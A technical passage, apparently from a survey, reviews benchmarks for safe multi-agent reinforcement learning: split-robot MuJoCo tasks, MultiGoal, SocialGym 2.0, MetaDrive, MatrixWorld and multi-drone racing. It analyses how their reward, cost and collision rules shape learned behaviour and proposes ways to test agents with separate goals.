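The budgets also vary widely. Gu and colleagues used 0.2 for the Ant, 5 for HalfCheetah and 30 for the peg task. Each unsafe time step uses 1 unit of the budget, so, ignoring the discount, the Ant may have one unsafe step in five episodes of 1,000 steps, while the two arms in the peg task may have 30 in a single episode of 2,000 steps. If a paper reports that its method "satisfies the constraints" in both tasks, readers have to look up the budgets to learn how many unsafe steps that allows.

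### Still the usual test in 2026

Papers from 2026 still use these suites. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* tests its method on three velocity tasks, two with the Ant and one with HalfCheetah. *Co2PO* uses the velocity tasks together with Safety-Gymnasium's MultiGoal navigation tasks. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Jiang and Kong, 2026) models the whole problem of safe multi-agent learning as a fully cooperative game and cites earlier work as precedent. Outside safety research, *Flowing Faster to Coordinate* (2026) calls the original Multi-Agent MuJoCo widely used.

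One exception is *TRIDENT* (2026), which evaluates a safe multi-agent method on computing tasks for drones, on managing a road intersection and on a variant of the computer game StarCraft. A handful of papers is too small a sample to show what share of the field uses each suite. But anyone who proposes a new safe method will probably have to report results on the split robots, because existing methods have published scores there to compare against.

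### What a good score supports

A method that does well on these tasks can keep an average cost within a limit while several policies, each with its own partial view, move the same body. This is difficult because the policies are so tightly coupled, and a method that fails here is unlikely to manage two robot arms carrying a shared load.

In the unconstrained results of Ji and colleagues, a single agent controlling all eight of the Ant's motors earned a reward of about 5,900. Two agents controlling four motors each earned about 4,260 under one learning method and 5,370 under another. The gap suggests how much of the difficulty comes from dividing the motors between agents. Differences in training may also explain part of the gap, but conflicting goals can't.

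The safety problem, however, is the same one a single controller would have: going faster earns more reward but breaks the speed limit. The unconstrained pair that earned 4,260 was over the limit for 894 time steps per episode. Two constrained methods brought this close to zero but lost nearly half the reward. These numbers show how well a method balances speed against the limit, but not whether its agents would yield to a rival at a doorway or leave a safe gap for the car behind.

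A method that works when agents share a body may not work when their goals differ. In *Co2PO*, agents that predict danger use a common message board to post their position, an intended direction and a signal for yielding. With a shared reward, no agent gains by misleading the others. If one robot gained from another's delay, it might learn to signal that it will yield and then go first, or to signal danger so that others stop. The paper's scores on the velocity tasks don't show whether this would happen, because an agent in those tasks never benefits from a misleading signal.

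All the agents in these tests also come from the same training run. The Ant's front legs have only ever walked with one set of back legs. This is reasonable for a single robot, but cars from different manufacturers share the road without having been trained together.

### Turning a split robot into a test of separate goals

No published suite seems to have agents that share a body but have separate goals. *OmniPiano* (2026), a suite for dexterous piano playing, covers both safe and multi-agent learning, and a piece in which each hand has its own notes might suit the purpose. However, the suite evaluates safety while preserving "the underlying musical objective", so the hands may share one reward, and anyone considering the suite would need to check this.

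Two older tasks each have some of the features needed. In *MESA* (2024), two agents control the two hinges of a swimming robot, and each hinge has a target angle. Both agents get the same reward, which is 1 if both angles are close to their targets, 0.5 if neither is, and 0 if only one is. None of the comparison methods found the better outcome, because an agent that moves to its target first lowers the reward for both. Rewarding each agent for its own hinge's angle would fix this, but it might also leave the agents with no conflict, because both hinges can reach their targets at once. Separate targets create a conflict only if reaching one makes it harder to reach the other.

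*Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition* (2017) does give each agent its own reward, but the agents have separate bodies. In its running task, each ant or humanoid gets the usual reward for walking minus its distance from its own goal. If two agents shared a torso and had goals at opposite ends of a track, every step towards one goal would be a step away from the other, so the sum of the two distances would stay constant. The game would then be zero-sum between the goals, and the agents would have nothing to gain by cooperating.

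A designer who wants to convert one of the standard tasks could proceed as follows.

1. Give each limb or arm its own target and reward it only for that, without changing the physics.
2. Keep the costs separate from the rewards. Where possible, charge each agent for what happens to its own part of the body.
3. Check that each target is reachable alone. Let one learner control all the motors and pursue a single agent's target within every budget, then repeat this for each of the other agents.
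4. Check that a safe joint solution exists. Train on the sum of the rewards and see whether the result stays within every budget and gives each agent some minimum reward. Without the minimum, a robot that stands still would often pass.
5. Report every agent's reward and cost separately. *Co2PO* follows the usual convention of averaging both over the agents, which loses nothing when the reward is shared but can hide one agent's gain at another's expense.

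If training in the fourth step finds a safe solution, the designer knows that one exists. If it doesn't, there may still be one that the learner missed.

### An illustration: an Ant with two headings

Nobody seems to have published the following conversion. The Ant walks on open ground, with agent F in control of the front legs and agent B in control of the back legs. (Anyone who builds this from the description by Ji and colleagues should check the code, because their table for the second agent lists the front-leg motors again, apparently by mistake.)

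Each agent has a heading, an arrow of length 1 on the ground, and the angle between the two headings is $\theta$. If $v$ is the velocity of the torso, the rewards in each time step are

$$r_F = v \cdot u_F, \qquad r_B = v \cdot u_B,$$

so each agent's reward is the robot's speed in that agent's direction. The other terms of the original reward can stay, with each agent paying for the energy that its own motors use. At a given speed, the agents get these shares of what they would earn if the robot walked exactly their way:

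| Angle between headings | Robot follows F's heading | Robot walks midway |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | F 100%, B 100% | 100% each |
| 60° | F 100%, B 50% | 87% each |
| 90° | F 100%, B 0% | 71% each |
| 120° | F 100%, B −50% | 50% each |
| 180° | F 100%, B −100% | 0% each |

The angle controls how much the agents' goals conflict. At 0° they share the original team task, and at 180° whatever one agent gains the other loses. About 90° seems a reasonable starting point, since the agents disagree but both do fairly well if they compromise.

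The shared-reward control is unusually simple here. If $m$ is the heading midway between the two, then

$$r_F + r_B = 2\cos(\theta/2)\,(v \cdot m).$$

This is the ordinary Ant task rotated by half the angle, with the reward for movement multiplied by a constant. Existing methods can train the Ant to walk in a straight line, so this control should avoid the training failure that Peng and colleagues had with their cars.

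Using the existing speed limit as the cost would make the agents look safer the more their goals conflicted, only because they cancel out each other's effort. Suppose, as a crude model, that each half of the Ant can add up to 2 metres per second to the torso's velocity in any direction. Without a budget for the cost, each agent does best by pushing at full strength along its own heading, whatever the other does. If the headings are an angle $\theta$ apart, the torso moves midway between them at $4\cos(\theta/2)$ metres per second, which is 4.0 at 0°, 2.8 at 90° and 2.0 at 120°. The limit is 2.522, so violations disappear once the angle passes about 102°.

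Enforcing the limit doesn't solve this. At 90°, a team can have each half of the robot push gently along the middle, so that the robot walks at exactly 2.522. With separate rewards, one equilibrium has both agents pushing at full strength, about 51° to either side of the middle. The sideways pushes cancel, and the torso moves as before. The rewards (before the energy penalty) are the same in both cases and the cost is zero, even though in the second case the legs strain against each other through the torso.

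So the converted task needs different costs, and the other suites have suitable ones. Both agents could incur a cost when the torso's height leaves the range from 0.2 to 1.0 metres, which is how Gu and colleagues detect toppling. Each agent could also incur a separate cost when one of its leg joints leaves a safe range narrower than the joint's full range, as in the hand tasks. If the front legs drag a back leg joint out of its safe range, agent B incurs that cost and agent F may not.

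To check each heading separately, a single learner would control all eight motors with only $r_F$ as its reward, and then with only $r_B$. The designer might require that each agent earn at least half as much in the joint solution as in its own check. If the robot walks midway between the headings at the same speed as in the checks, each agent earns exactly half when the headings are 120° apart, so larger angles fail this test. The main experiment would train the agents on separate rewards at angles such as 0°, 30°, 60° and 90°, and plot the joint and toppling costs against the angle. If these costs rise while those of the summed-reward runs stay flat, separate goals are the likely cause.

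The two-headed Ant is artificial, because nobody would build a robot whose front and back have different destinations. The hand tasks may be a more natural starting point, since two companies could plausibly have robots at the same workbench. In Safety-Gymnasium's Hand Over Catch task, one hand throws an object to the other, and both can move their bases. Suppose each hand gets a reward when the object arrives, minus a penalty for its own movement, and only the throwing hand has a limit on its finger. The catching hand then saves effort by staying where it is, even if the longer throw forces the throwing hand's finger past its limit. If the hands instead shared the summed reward and the finger cost, the catching hand would do better to move closer whenever the movement penalty was smaller than the harm prevented.

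## Navigation and driving environments in which each agent has its own goal

Several simulators give each agent its own body and destination, so a designer doesn't have to split a robot into several agents to get different goals. But some of them rarely force the agents to meet, and some have no cost signal separate from the reward. Researchers also often train the agents on the sum of their rewards, which makes it a team task even though the environment gives each agent its own goal.

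### Two robots with targets of different colours

Safety-Gymnasium's *MultiGoal* tasks place two robots in a square arena with a red target and a blue one. A robot earns reward only from the target of its own colour. In each time step it gets

$$r_t = (D_{\text{last}} - D_{\text{now}})\,\beta,$$

where $D$ is its distance from the target and $\beta$ is a constant, and it gets a bonus each time it arrives. MultiGoal resembles a single-robot task called Goal. In that task, as Ji and colleagues explain, the target then jumps to a random place and the robot sets off again. Every MultiGoal episode lasts 1,000 steps, whatever the robots hit.

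The tasks have three levels. Level 0 has no costs. Level 1 adds eight hazards, which are areas that produce a cost when a robot enters them, and a vase that produces none. Level 2 has ten hazards and ten vases, and touching or moving a vase also produces a cost.

According to the descriptions of levels 1 and 2, the robots should avoid colliding with each other, but the lists of costs contain only hazards and vases. If the lists are complete, a robot incurs no cost for ramming the other. The simulated range sensors for these tasks detect targets, hazards and vases but not the other robot, and a robot that can't detect the other can hardly learn to give way to it. The documentation may be incomplete, so both points are worth checking in the code before using MultiGoal.

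Adding a cost for contact would not create much conflict by itself. Over an episode the distance rewards add up to $\beta$ times the distance gained, so a robot that backs up one metre to let the other pass loses $\beta$, regains it on the way forward, and loses only time. If it waits for 20 steps, which is 2% of the episode, it reaches roughly 2% fewer targets. In an open square it can usually drive around the other robot, so few of these encounters would qualify as social mini-games. Robots and objects also start in a square whose sides grow from 2 units at level 0 to 4 at level 2, so the robots start closest together at level 0, which has no costs.

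Whether the robots learn from separate rewards depends on both the environment and the training code. The MultiGoal documentation gives the reward formula for a single robot but doesn't specify whether the environment returns two rewards or their sum. Ji and colleagues define the multi-agent problem for the whole suite with one common reward. *Co2PO*, which runs on MultiGoal, also maximises a single reward objective for all agents. The published MultiGoal scores are therefore probably for teams that share a reward.

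To test whether the environment returns a separate reward for each robot, a researcher can hold the blue robot still and drive the red one towards its target. If only the red robot's reward changes, the rewards are separate. The next step is to search the training code for a line that adds or averages the rewards before the agents learn from them.

Adding a real conflict to MultiGoal seems feasible, since Ji and colleagues estimate that a custom environment takes about 100 lines of code. A designer could add a wall with a gap one robot wide, put each robot's target on the far side, let the robots sense each other, and penalize contact. This would recreate the doorway with two delivery robots.

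When each robot has its own reward, there is no single best score to aim for. One possible reference is the set of reward pairs that a single controller driving both robots can achieve within the budgets. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Aggregation for Constrained Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Hong and colleagues, 2024) describes a method of this kind. It trains one policy on several rewards, and the user sets their relative importance afterwards. The method aims to cover the policies that no other safe policy beats on every reward. Suppose the controller can safely reach 10 points for red and 4 for blue, 8 for each, or 4 and 10. If two separately trained robots stay within their budgets but score only 5 points each, both could have done better. The controller does not itself test how robots with separate goals behave, because it makes both robots' decisions.

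### Three particles and a shared filter

The multi-agent particle environment is a two-dimensional simulation in which each agent is a disc that chooses its own acceleration. *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems with Continuous Action Spaces* (Sheebaelhamd, Zisis and colleagues, 2021) uses it with three agents, each with its own target. An agent's reward decreases with distance from its target, and collisions reduce it further. Each agent also has two constraints, separate from the reward, one for each agent it might hit. Its design comes close to what a benchmark needs, because the agents have individual rewards, can physically affect one another, and have a safety signal separate from the reward.

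The scene may be too easy. The researchers compared an ordinary learner with two versions of a safety filter that corrects the agents' actions. Under normal conditions, agents using either filter never collided in training or testing. To tell the two filters apart, the researchers had to add random disturbances or start the agents in unsafe positions.

With disturbances, all three methods reached similar rewards during training. This suggests that the agents gave up very little to avoid one another, and therefore that their goals hardly conflict. The comparison isn't clean, though, because the reward includes the collision penalty, which agents with a filter avoid.

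The filter also takes the decision about who yields away from the agents. It looks at all the proposed actions together and makes the smallest total correction that satisfies the constraints. Suppose two agents propose accelerations $p_1$ and $p_2$ towards each other, and safety requires that the two add up to at most $b$. If the proposals exceed the limit, minimising the sum of the squared changes gives

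$$a_1 = \frac{p_1 - p_2 + b}{2}, \qquad a_2 = \frac{p_2 - p_1 + b}{2}.$$

If the first agent proposes one unit more, it gets half a unit more and the second agent gets half a unit less. An agent with its own reward could therefore gain by exaggerating, at least until both agents propose the maximum. Sheebaelhamd and colleagues do not report whether their agents learned this. Researchers who use such a filter should record both the proposed and the corrected actions, because they can't detect this kind of competition from the collision count alone.

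Other particle tasks have costs but no separate goals. Aydeniz, Marchesini and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Multiagent Coordination via Entropic Exploration*, use three such tasks, each with one joint reward for all agents. Their comparison of a cost budget for each agent with a single budget for the team is still useful for deciding how to assign costs. They argue that safety in a cooperative task is a property of the whole team, since a collision between two agents can make everyone fail.

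That reason doesn't apply when the agents have different owners, but a common cost could still help discourage harm to bystanders. A car that cuts in and causes a crash behind it would be penalized, but so would every uninvolved car on the road. With 30 cars, each one would also struggle to learn which of its own actions had raised the common cost, much as Peng and colleagues' cars failed to learn from everyone's average reward.

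### Forcing the agents to meet

*The Sidewalk Problem* (Isele and Fujimura, 2018) presents a benchmark in which two agents approach each other on a narrow strip, each heading for a goal on the far side, and at least one has to leave its best path. The benchmark has a grid version and a continuous version, in which an agent moves at up to 1 metre per second and can't stop instantly. In both, an agent gets 0.5 for reaching its goal, loses 0.5 for hitting the other agent or a wall, and loses 0.01 in every time step. Neither version has a cost signal separate from this reward.

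Isele and Fujimura call this a cooperative game because a collision hurts both agents, but the rewards can be separate. With the separate reward, each agent gets points only for its own arrival. With the cooperative reward, it also gets points when the other agent arrives. They compared the two in the continuous version of the game and found that the learner succeeded more often with the cooperative reward. They suggest that this reward discourages paths that force the other agent into a risky adjustment.

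This is close to the shared-reward control for a test of different goals, but only one of the two agents was learning, while the other followed a planner that recomputed its route at every step. The comparison therefore shows how a selfish learner treats a partner that tries to reach its goal by an ordinary planning method. The results are averaged over only three runs.

The grid version has a clearer example of one agent relying on another. The planner penalizes squares near the learner, so it steers around it. The learner tended to head straight for its goal and make the planner adjust, which often pushed the planner close to a wall, where a random move could cause a crash. The learner's own reward encouraged this, because it included a penalty for leaving the centre line. If the planner hits the wall, the collision is the planner's, although the learner's path helped to cause it.

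Isele and Fujimura also let one learning algorithm control both agents. In the continuous version, they gave only one agent extra reward for getting closer to its goal. The algorithm moved the other agent safely out of the way and left it there. The run had few collisions, but only one agent reached its goal. A benchmark with separate goals should therefore report success for each agent, since a total would not show which one failed.

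The simulator in *SOCIALGYM 2.0* (Sprague, Chandra and colleagues, 2023) offers a wider choice of encounters, with an open space, a doorway, a hallway, an intersection, a roundabout and maps of university buildings. Each robot follows a path through a network of points, and in the paper's experiments it chooses only whether to go or stop. A local planner carries out "go" by looking for a trajectory that no robot or wall blocks. Unlike in MultiGoal's open arena, a designer can guarantee that robots will conflict if they ignore one another, by giving them paths through the same point.

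Each robot has its own reward and its own goal, which the others can't observe. A robot gets 100 for reaching its goal, plus a further reward for progress, and loses 10 for colliding and 1 for every step before it arrives. If all the robots stand nearly still for 100 steps, the episode ends and each robot that has not arrived loses 100,000.

These numbers make the penalty for collisions relatively small. One collision carries the same penalty as ten steps of waiting, and a standstill carries the same penalty as 10,000 collisions. The training code rescales the rewards, which may weaken the largest penalty, but the rewards still strongly favor breaking a deadlock, even by colliding. A designer who wants to study safety should change these values first.

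The published results also show why collision counts should be reported with success rates. In the selected results below, the success rates are averages over runs with three to ten robots, and the collision figures may cover a different mix of robot numbers. CADRL is an established method that penalises a robot for colliding or getting too close to others. The two "order" methods reward robots for passing through a conflict zone one after another.

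| Scene | Method | Collisions per episode | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doorway | CADRL | 0.00 | 17% |
| Doorway | Any order | 0.32 | 50% |
| Roundabout | Fixed order | 0.00 | 0% |
| Roundabout | CADRL with memory | 0.24 | 11% |
| Hallway | Local planner only | 2.80 | 1% |

At the roundabout, the fixed-order method would rank first for avoiding collisions, even though it never succeeded. At the doorway, CADRL had no collisions but succeeded a third as often as the method that let the robots pass in any order.

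Success also fell sharply as the number of robots grew. The any-order method succeeded at the doorway in 72% of runs with three robots and in 4% with ten. If a run counts as a success only when every robot arrives, part of this drop would occur even if each robot's chance of arriving stayed the same. For example, robots that each arrive independently 90% of the time would all arrive in 73% of runs with three robots and 35% with ten. Crowding and the robots' training in groups of at most five probably explain much of the rest.

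Sprague and colleagues also tried different reward settings at the intersection with four robots, and removing the collision penalty seemed to work best. They call this surprising and say it needs more investigation. The penalty may have hurt performance because robots learn to hesitate when collisions are penalized, as in the narrow passage. The paper also reports signs that robots trained with the penalty cope better in larger groups, so removing it may not be a good general rule.

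Each robot has its own reward, but the paper's stated objective is to maximise the sum of these rewards. To study separate goals, a user has to train each robot only on its own reward, and can use the paper's objective as the control.

### What happens after a collision

The simulator's response to a collision can change what the agents learn. Suppose a robot is stuck behind a rival that won't move. Waiting costs it $s$ points per step, $k$ steps remain, and a collision costs $C$ points and ends the episode. Ignoring the discount, the robot does better by crashing whenever

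$$C < sk.$$

In the sidewalk problem, the penalty per step $s$ is 0.01 and the collision penalty $C$ is 0.5. If a crash ends the run, a stuck agent therefore loses less reward by crashing than by waiting whenever more than 50 of the 300 steps remain. Isele and Fujimura warn about the opposite failure, in which agents stand still for the whole run because moving seems too risky. Both failures come from the balance between the two penalties.

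SocialGym 2.0 has an optional component that ends the episode when robots collide. With the default rewards, a stuck robot would earn more reward by crashing if its expected wait exceeded ten steps. Without this component, the robot would receive the collision penalty and still have to wait, so crashing would help it only if the impact moved the other robot out of the way. Two research groups using the same map and rewards could therefore train robots with quite different collision behavior if only one group enabled the component.

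*MatrixWorld* (Sun, Chang and colleagues, 2023) makes the response to a collision part of the task definition. Its environment is a grid on which pursuers chase evaders. Two agents may not enter the same square or swap squares, but an agent may move into a square that another is just leaving.

When agents break these rules, MatrixWorld applies one of three outcomes. The agents may disappear, as after a crash between drones; they may both stay where they were, like bumper cars; or an agent may reach the square and carry on. The outcome can differ between the two sides, so that a predator survives a collision and its prey doesn't. Nine variants of the game combine these outcomes.

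Blame depends on who collides. An agent that hits an obstacle is responsible for the collision, and two teammates who collide are both responsible. When opponents collide, Sun and colleagues let the designer decide who is responsible, because possibly only one side intended the collision. The environment also returns collision data separately from the reward, so a user can turn collisions into a cost.

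Some of the paper's criticism applies to multi-agent simulators in general. Agents are supposed to move simultaneously, but a program may process them one after another. If two robots enter a doorway together and the code always moves A first, A gets through and B finds the way blocked. The robots may then learn that A goes first and B waits. The processing order would coordinate them, as the traffic light does in the narrow passage, and the absence of collisions would be an artifact of the program. A simple check is to swap the order of the agents and run the test again.

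MatrixWorld is less suitable for studying ordinary conflicts between goals. In the paper's experiments, a pursuer gains 10 for a capture and the evader loses 10. Harming the other side is therefore the pursuer's task, and it would make no sense to count captures as violations. The useful violations to count are collisions with obstacles and teammates, each of which carries a penalty of 12. A pursuer loses more by colliding with a teammate than it gains from a capture, and a cornered evader loses less by letting itself be caught than by hitting something.

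In some MatrixWorld variants, pursuers capture an evader by surrounding it until it can't move. They deliberately create a state that the other environments produce by accident, in which an agent has no safe action left. However, an agent on a grid has no momentum, so MatrixWorld can't represent two cars that are still apart but moving too fast to stop. It is better for checking collision rules with little compute than for predicting how robots will behave.

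In its experiments, pursuers and evaders that learned only against the other side's latest version periodically gained and lost skills against particular opponents during training. The problem faded when both sides trained against all past opponents. A test that uses only the final opponents could therefore miss a weakness that an earlier opponent would have exposed.

### Cars in traffic

*MetaDrive* (2021) is a driving simulator with single-agent and multi-agent tasks. It can generate unlimited road layouts and import traffic scenes from real data. The paper lists safe exploration and multi-agent traffic as separate benchmarks, so a user who wants both cars with different goals and a safety constraint has to combine the two.

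In the multi-agent tasks, many cars share the road and each receives its own reward. Cars can crash, block a junction, or cut in and force others to brake, so this environment gives agents more ways to endanger one another than any of the other environments here. Peng and colleagues trained cars in scenes of this kind for their work on coordinated policy optimisation.

MetaDrive's *Demonstration on MultigoalIntersection* is a task for a single learning vehicle, although its name suggests a junction where cars have different destinations. Separate settings determine whether an episode ends when the car hits another vehicle or an object, and the demonstration turns both off. A published crash rate from MetaDrive is therefore hard to interpret without knowing these settings.

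Researchers have trained MetaDrive's cars on several different objectives. Peng and colleagues' basic version rewards each car for its own driving. Their main method uses a blend,

$$\tilde r_i = \cos(\phi)\, r_i + \sin(\phi)\, \bar r_i,$$

where $r_i$ is the car's own reward, $\bar r_i$ is the average reward of the cars near it and $\phi$ is an angle. At 0° a car considers only itself, at 45° it gives the two parts equal weight, and at 90° it considers only its neighbours. Apart from the overall scale, this is the same as adding $w = \tan\phi$ times the neighbours' average to the car's own reward.

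The method adjusts the angle during training to improve the result for all the cars. This suits someone who wants traffic to flow, but a test of separate goals needs to control the angle itself. Manufacturers don't have to accept the angle that is best for everyone else's cars. To plot collisions against the blend, a designer would have to fix the angle in each run.

*Unifying Agent Interaction and World Information for Multi-agent Coordination* (2025) describes its MetaDrive task as both cooperative and competitive. It defines each car's cooperative reward as the sum of the individual rewards of all cars within communication range. If a car adds this sum to its own reward, its own reward gets half the total weight when one neighbour is in range and only an eleventh when there are ten. Light and heavy traffic would then be difficult to compare, because each car would give more weight to other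 cars' rewards as traffic increased.

*Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey, 2025) trains the cars on the sum of all their rewards, so they form a team. Its method aims to keep a learner within a cost limit by rewarding it for staying clear of the limit before any violation occurs. The experiment can show whether this works with many vehicles, but not whether they would stay within the limit if each gained by pushing ahead of the others.

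Methods compared on MetaDrive may differ in whether they train selfish cars, considerate cars or teams. Anyone who reports such results should state which rewards each car learned from and which rewards were added up to give the score. Selfish cars can reasonably be scored by their total reward, for example to measure how much selfishness lowers it, provided that the total is not used in training.

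Success is usually measured by the share of cars that reach their destinations, but a separate measure of crashes is needed. A car that fails to arrive may have crashed, left the road or run out of time. The success rate also doesn't show how safely the other cars drove, because a car that cuts in front of another and then arrives still counts as a success.

A crash detector can register that two cars touched, but not that a third car forced one of them to brake. To find that out, a researcher would have to replay the seconds before the crash with a different action for the third car.

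How a simulator handles crashed cars also affects the cars that weren't in the crash. If it removes the wrecks at once, the cars behind are unaffected, but wrecks that stay block the junction and may cause further crashes. A designer interested in chains of accidents should leave crashed cars on the road for some time, even though this makes training slower and the results noisier.

*Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* also trains cars that each have their own goal, as in MetaDrive, and its reward includes a collision penalty. As with SocialGym 2.0, a user who wants to set a limit on collisions would have to remove the penalty from the reward and record collisions as a cost.

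### Choosing an environment

SocialGym 2.0 probably needs the fewest changes to serve as a first test of separate goals, because its doorways and hallways already force robots to meet. The designer would train each robot on its own reward, report collisions as a cost and reduce the very large penalty for standing still.

MetaDrive is the better choice for studying harm to bystanders, which requires at least three agents and realistic braking. MultiGoal's main advantage is that constrained methods already run on it, but its scores mostly measure how well each robot avoids fixed hazards unless the robots have to pass each other and are penalized for contact.

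| Environment | Rewards | How agents endanger each other | Cost apart from reward | Who pays | After a collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-Gymnasium MultiGoal | Own target; published training probably uses one joint reward | Bumping or blocking in an open arena | Yes, for hazards and vases; none listed for contact between robots | Each robot has its own costs | Episode continues to 1,000 steps |
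| Particle world with three targets | Own target, with a collision penalty | Collisions on the way to the targets | Yes, as constraints on each pair | Both agents | Episode continues |
| Sidewalk problem | Own goal, or both agents' goals | Head-on meeting on a narrow strip | No | Any agent that hits something | Run probably ends |
| SocialGym 2.0 | Own goal; the written objective is the sum | Meetings at doorways, hallways and junctions | No, but it reports collision rates | Each robot that collides | Episode continues unless the user chooses to end it |
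| MatrixWorld | Pursuers gain by capture, evaders lose by it | Entering or swapping squares; surrounding an evader | No, but it returns collision data separately | Depends on who collides | Agents disappear, bounce back or carry on, depending on the variant |
| MetaDrive multi-agent traffic | Own driving; some researchers use blends or sums | Crashing, blocking, cutting in | Available for constrained methods | Probably each car that touches another | Depends on the settings |

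## Races and contests between robots

In a race, one robot can gain a place only if another loses one, and a crash on a real track can destroy both. Two studies from 2026 trained policies for such contests and tested them on real robots. In one, small drones raced through gates, and safety was one term in the reward. In the other, four-legged robots tried to run past an opponent, and a robot that broke a safety rule immediately lost the game.

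### Drone racing

In *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues trained quadrotors (drones with four propellers) to fly three laps of a 75-metre course with seven gates. Up to four drones raced in a real arena and up to eight in simulation. They started one metre apart, all at the same distance from the first gate, which is 1.5 metres wide. Several drones could fit through it side by side, but the fastest route is much the same for all of them.

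The drones can disturb one another without touching. Their propellers push air downwards, and a drone that flies through this *downwash* has to correct for it. The simulator includes a rough model of the effect. In a separate test, two drones flew in circles, with one drone half a metre above the other. A lower drone trained with downwash sped up to get ahead of the disturbed air. One trained without downwash stayed near the upper drone or fell behind, and its altitude varied.

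With the paper's coefficients filled in, each drone's reward per time step is

$$r_t = (d_{t-1} - d_t) \;-\; 0.005\,\lVert\omega_t\rVert \;-\; p_t \;+\; 0.01\,\frac{N - (\text{rank}_t - 1)}{N},$$

where $d_t$ is the distance in metres to the next gate, $\omega_t$ is how fast the drone is rotating, $N$ is the number of drones and $\text{rank}_t$ is the drone's current place. The proximity penalty $p_t$ applies only when the nearest rival is closer than 0.2 metres, twice the distance that counts as a collision. If $D$ is the distance to that rival and $v_t$ is the drone's velocity, then

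$$p_t = (0.01\,\lVert v_t\rVert + 1)\,\exp\!\Big(-7\,\frac{D - 0.1}{0.1}\Big).$$

At 14 metres per second, roughly the average speed in a fast race, this penalty is about 1.14 per step at the point of contact, 0.03 at 15 centimetres and 0.001 at 20. A drone earns about 0.28 per step for progress, so the penalty exceeds this reward only in the last two centimetres before contact.

The drones' interests are strictly opposed only in the last term of the reward, which has the same total across all the drones whatever their order. Ignoring the discount, a drone earns about 225 points for flying the whole course, while the last term adds only about 8 points for leading a four-drone race from start to finish and about 2 for coming last throughout.

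A collision with another drone carries a direct penalty of a little over 1 point and ends the drone's episode in 90% of cases. The other 10% represent light contacts that a drone can survive. With the paper's discount factor of 0.985, a drone in flight can expect about 19 more points for progress, so a collision lowers its expected total by about 18 points, mostly through lost progress. Gaining one place and keeping it is worth about 0.17 points, so a drone should accept only about one percentage point more risk of crashing to move up a place. A drone rewarded only for winning would accept far more risk, so the results show how safely drones fly when they have a fairly weak incentive to overtake.

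### Training against a league

The researchers compared several ways of training the drones. Some policies learned to fly alone and could not observe other drones. Others learned in groups of four, with each drone updating its own policy at the same time. The paper calls this method independent PPO, after the learning algorithm. A third kind of policy trained against saved earlier versions of itself.

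*League training* adds a fixed set of outside opponents to the saved versions. In each training iteration, one drone learns while its opponents stay frozen. With probability 75%, the opponents come from about 55 snapshots of the learner's past, with later snapshots more likely. Otherwise they come from a league of 20 fixed policies, of which four learned alone and 16 came from a group of four that learned together. The policies that learned alone fly fast and don't react to other drones, so the learner practises against opponents that won't yield. Early in training, the opponents are invisible and the learner can fly through them, which lets it learn the course before it has to avoid other drones.

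Geles and colleagues compared the methods in 64,000 simulated four-drone races, with line-ups drawn from all the methods. They also raced copies of a single policy against one another.

| How the policy trained | Average lap, mixed races | Result in mixed races | Result against its own copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 4.93 s | Failed to finish most races | With four drones, 85% chance of a collision at the first gate |
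| In a group of four learners | 5.02 s | Fewer collisions than solo training, but brittle against unfamiliar rivals | About 60% completion |
| Against its own past versions | 5.06 s | About 80% completion | About 90% completion with four drones |
| Against a league | 4.96 s | Highest completion | About 90% completion with four drones |

*Completion* is the average share of the 21 gates that a drone passes before it crashes or finishes. A drone that crashes just before the last gate still scores about 95%, so completion is not the share of drones that finish.

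Drones that had learned together almost never collided, because each had settled on a different path through the course. When copies of one of these drones raced each other, the completion rate fell to about 60%. The doorway example involves the same hazard, since each robot's policy is safe only if the other robot has learned the matching role. Racing the drones only against those they had trained with would not have revealed the problem.

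The league-trained drones' completion rate fell to 56% when eight copies raced, twice as many as in any training race. Their crash rate averaged 23.30% across races with one to eight drones, compared with 77.99% for policies trained alone. Geles and colleagues describe this as a reduction of over 50%; the relative reduction is 70%.

In the mixed races, nearly every method crashed mostly into opponents, and walls and gates accounted for a small fraction of crashes. The exception was a version of the league-trained policy without the network component that handles a varying number of rivals. It hit gates more often than it hit other drones, apparently because jumbled information about opponents disrupted its flying. In the races between copies, league training had the lowest rates of collision with opponents, walls and gates.

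The mixed races probably favour league training somewhat, because the league and the test line-ups both drew on policies that had learned alone or in groups. The league-trained drones may therefore have faced new opponents in the tests but few new styles of racing.

### The races in the arena

In the real races, the league-trained policy flew identical 220-gram drones without further training. The human opponent was Marvin Schaepper, a five-time Swiss national champion.

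| Race | Number of races | Completion, learned policy | Completion, human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solo | 13 learned, 10 human | 100% | 100% |
| Two learned drones | 3 | 100% | – |
| Three learned drones | 3 | 100% | – |
| Four learned drones | 3 | 90.87% | – |
| One learned drone and the human | 5 | 100% | 53.33% |
| Three learned drones and the human | 4 | 91.67% | 58.33% |

The learned drones beat the pilot in nearly every race. Geles and colleagues conclude that humans take more risks when they fall behind, whereas the learned policy keeps the same safety margins. Schaepper's own account supports the claim about humans, since he reported that a poor start forces a pilot onto riskier lines.

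But the comparison covers nine races against one pilot. The learned drones also received every rival's position and velocity from a motion-capture system, while Schaepper had only the video from his drone's camera. He was usually behind, so he had to attempt the overtaking. The small reward for rank may explain much of the learned drones' restraint, and the pilot presumably cared more about winning.

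### When the policy that crashes more wins more

The solo-trained policies had the highest crash rate in the mixed races but also won the largest share of them. Geles and colleagues accept that these policies may be the better choice if only first place counts, but they prefer league training under any scoring that rewards finishing consistently.

The scoring rule can change which policy ranks first. In an invented example, a reckless policy wins 40% of its races and crashes in the other 60%. A steady policy wins 25%, comes second in 35% and third in 30%, and crashes in 10%. The reckless policy ranks first if only wins count. If the first three places earn 3, 2 and 1 points, the steady policy ranks first, with an average of 1.75 points per race against 1.2.

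The reckless policy's success also depends on its rivals leaving room, as does that of the robot that always goes first through the narrow passage. If every drone used the reckless policy, some would crash at the first gate in most races. A leaderboard of wins therefore partly measures how many careful policies the organisers included, so benchmarks should report the line-up and the crash rate with every result.

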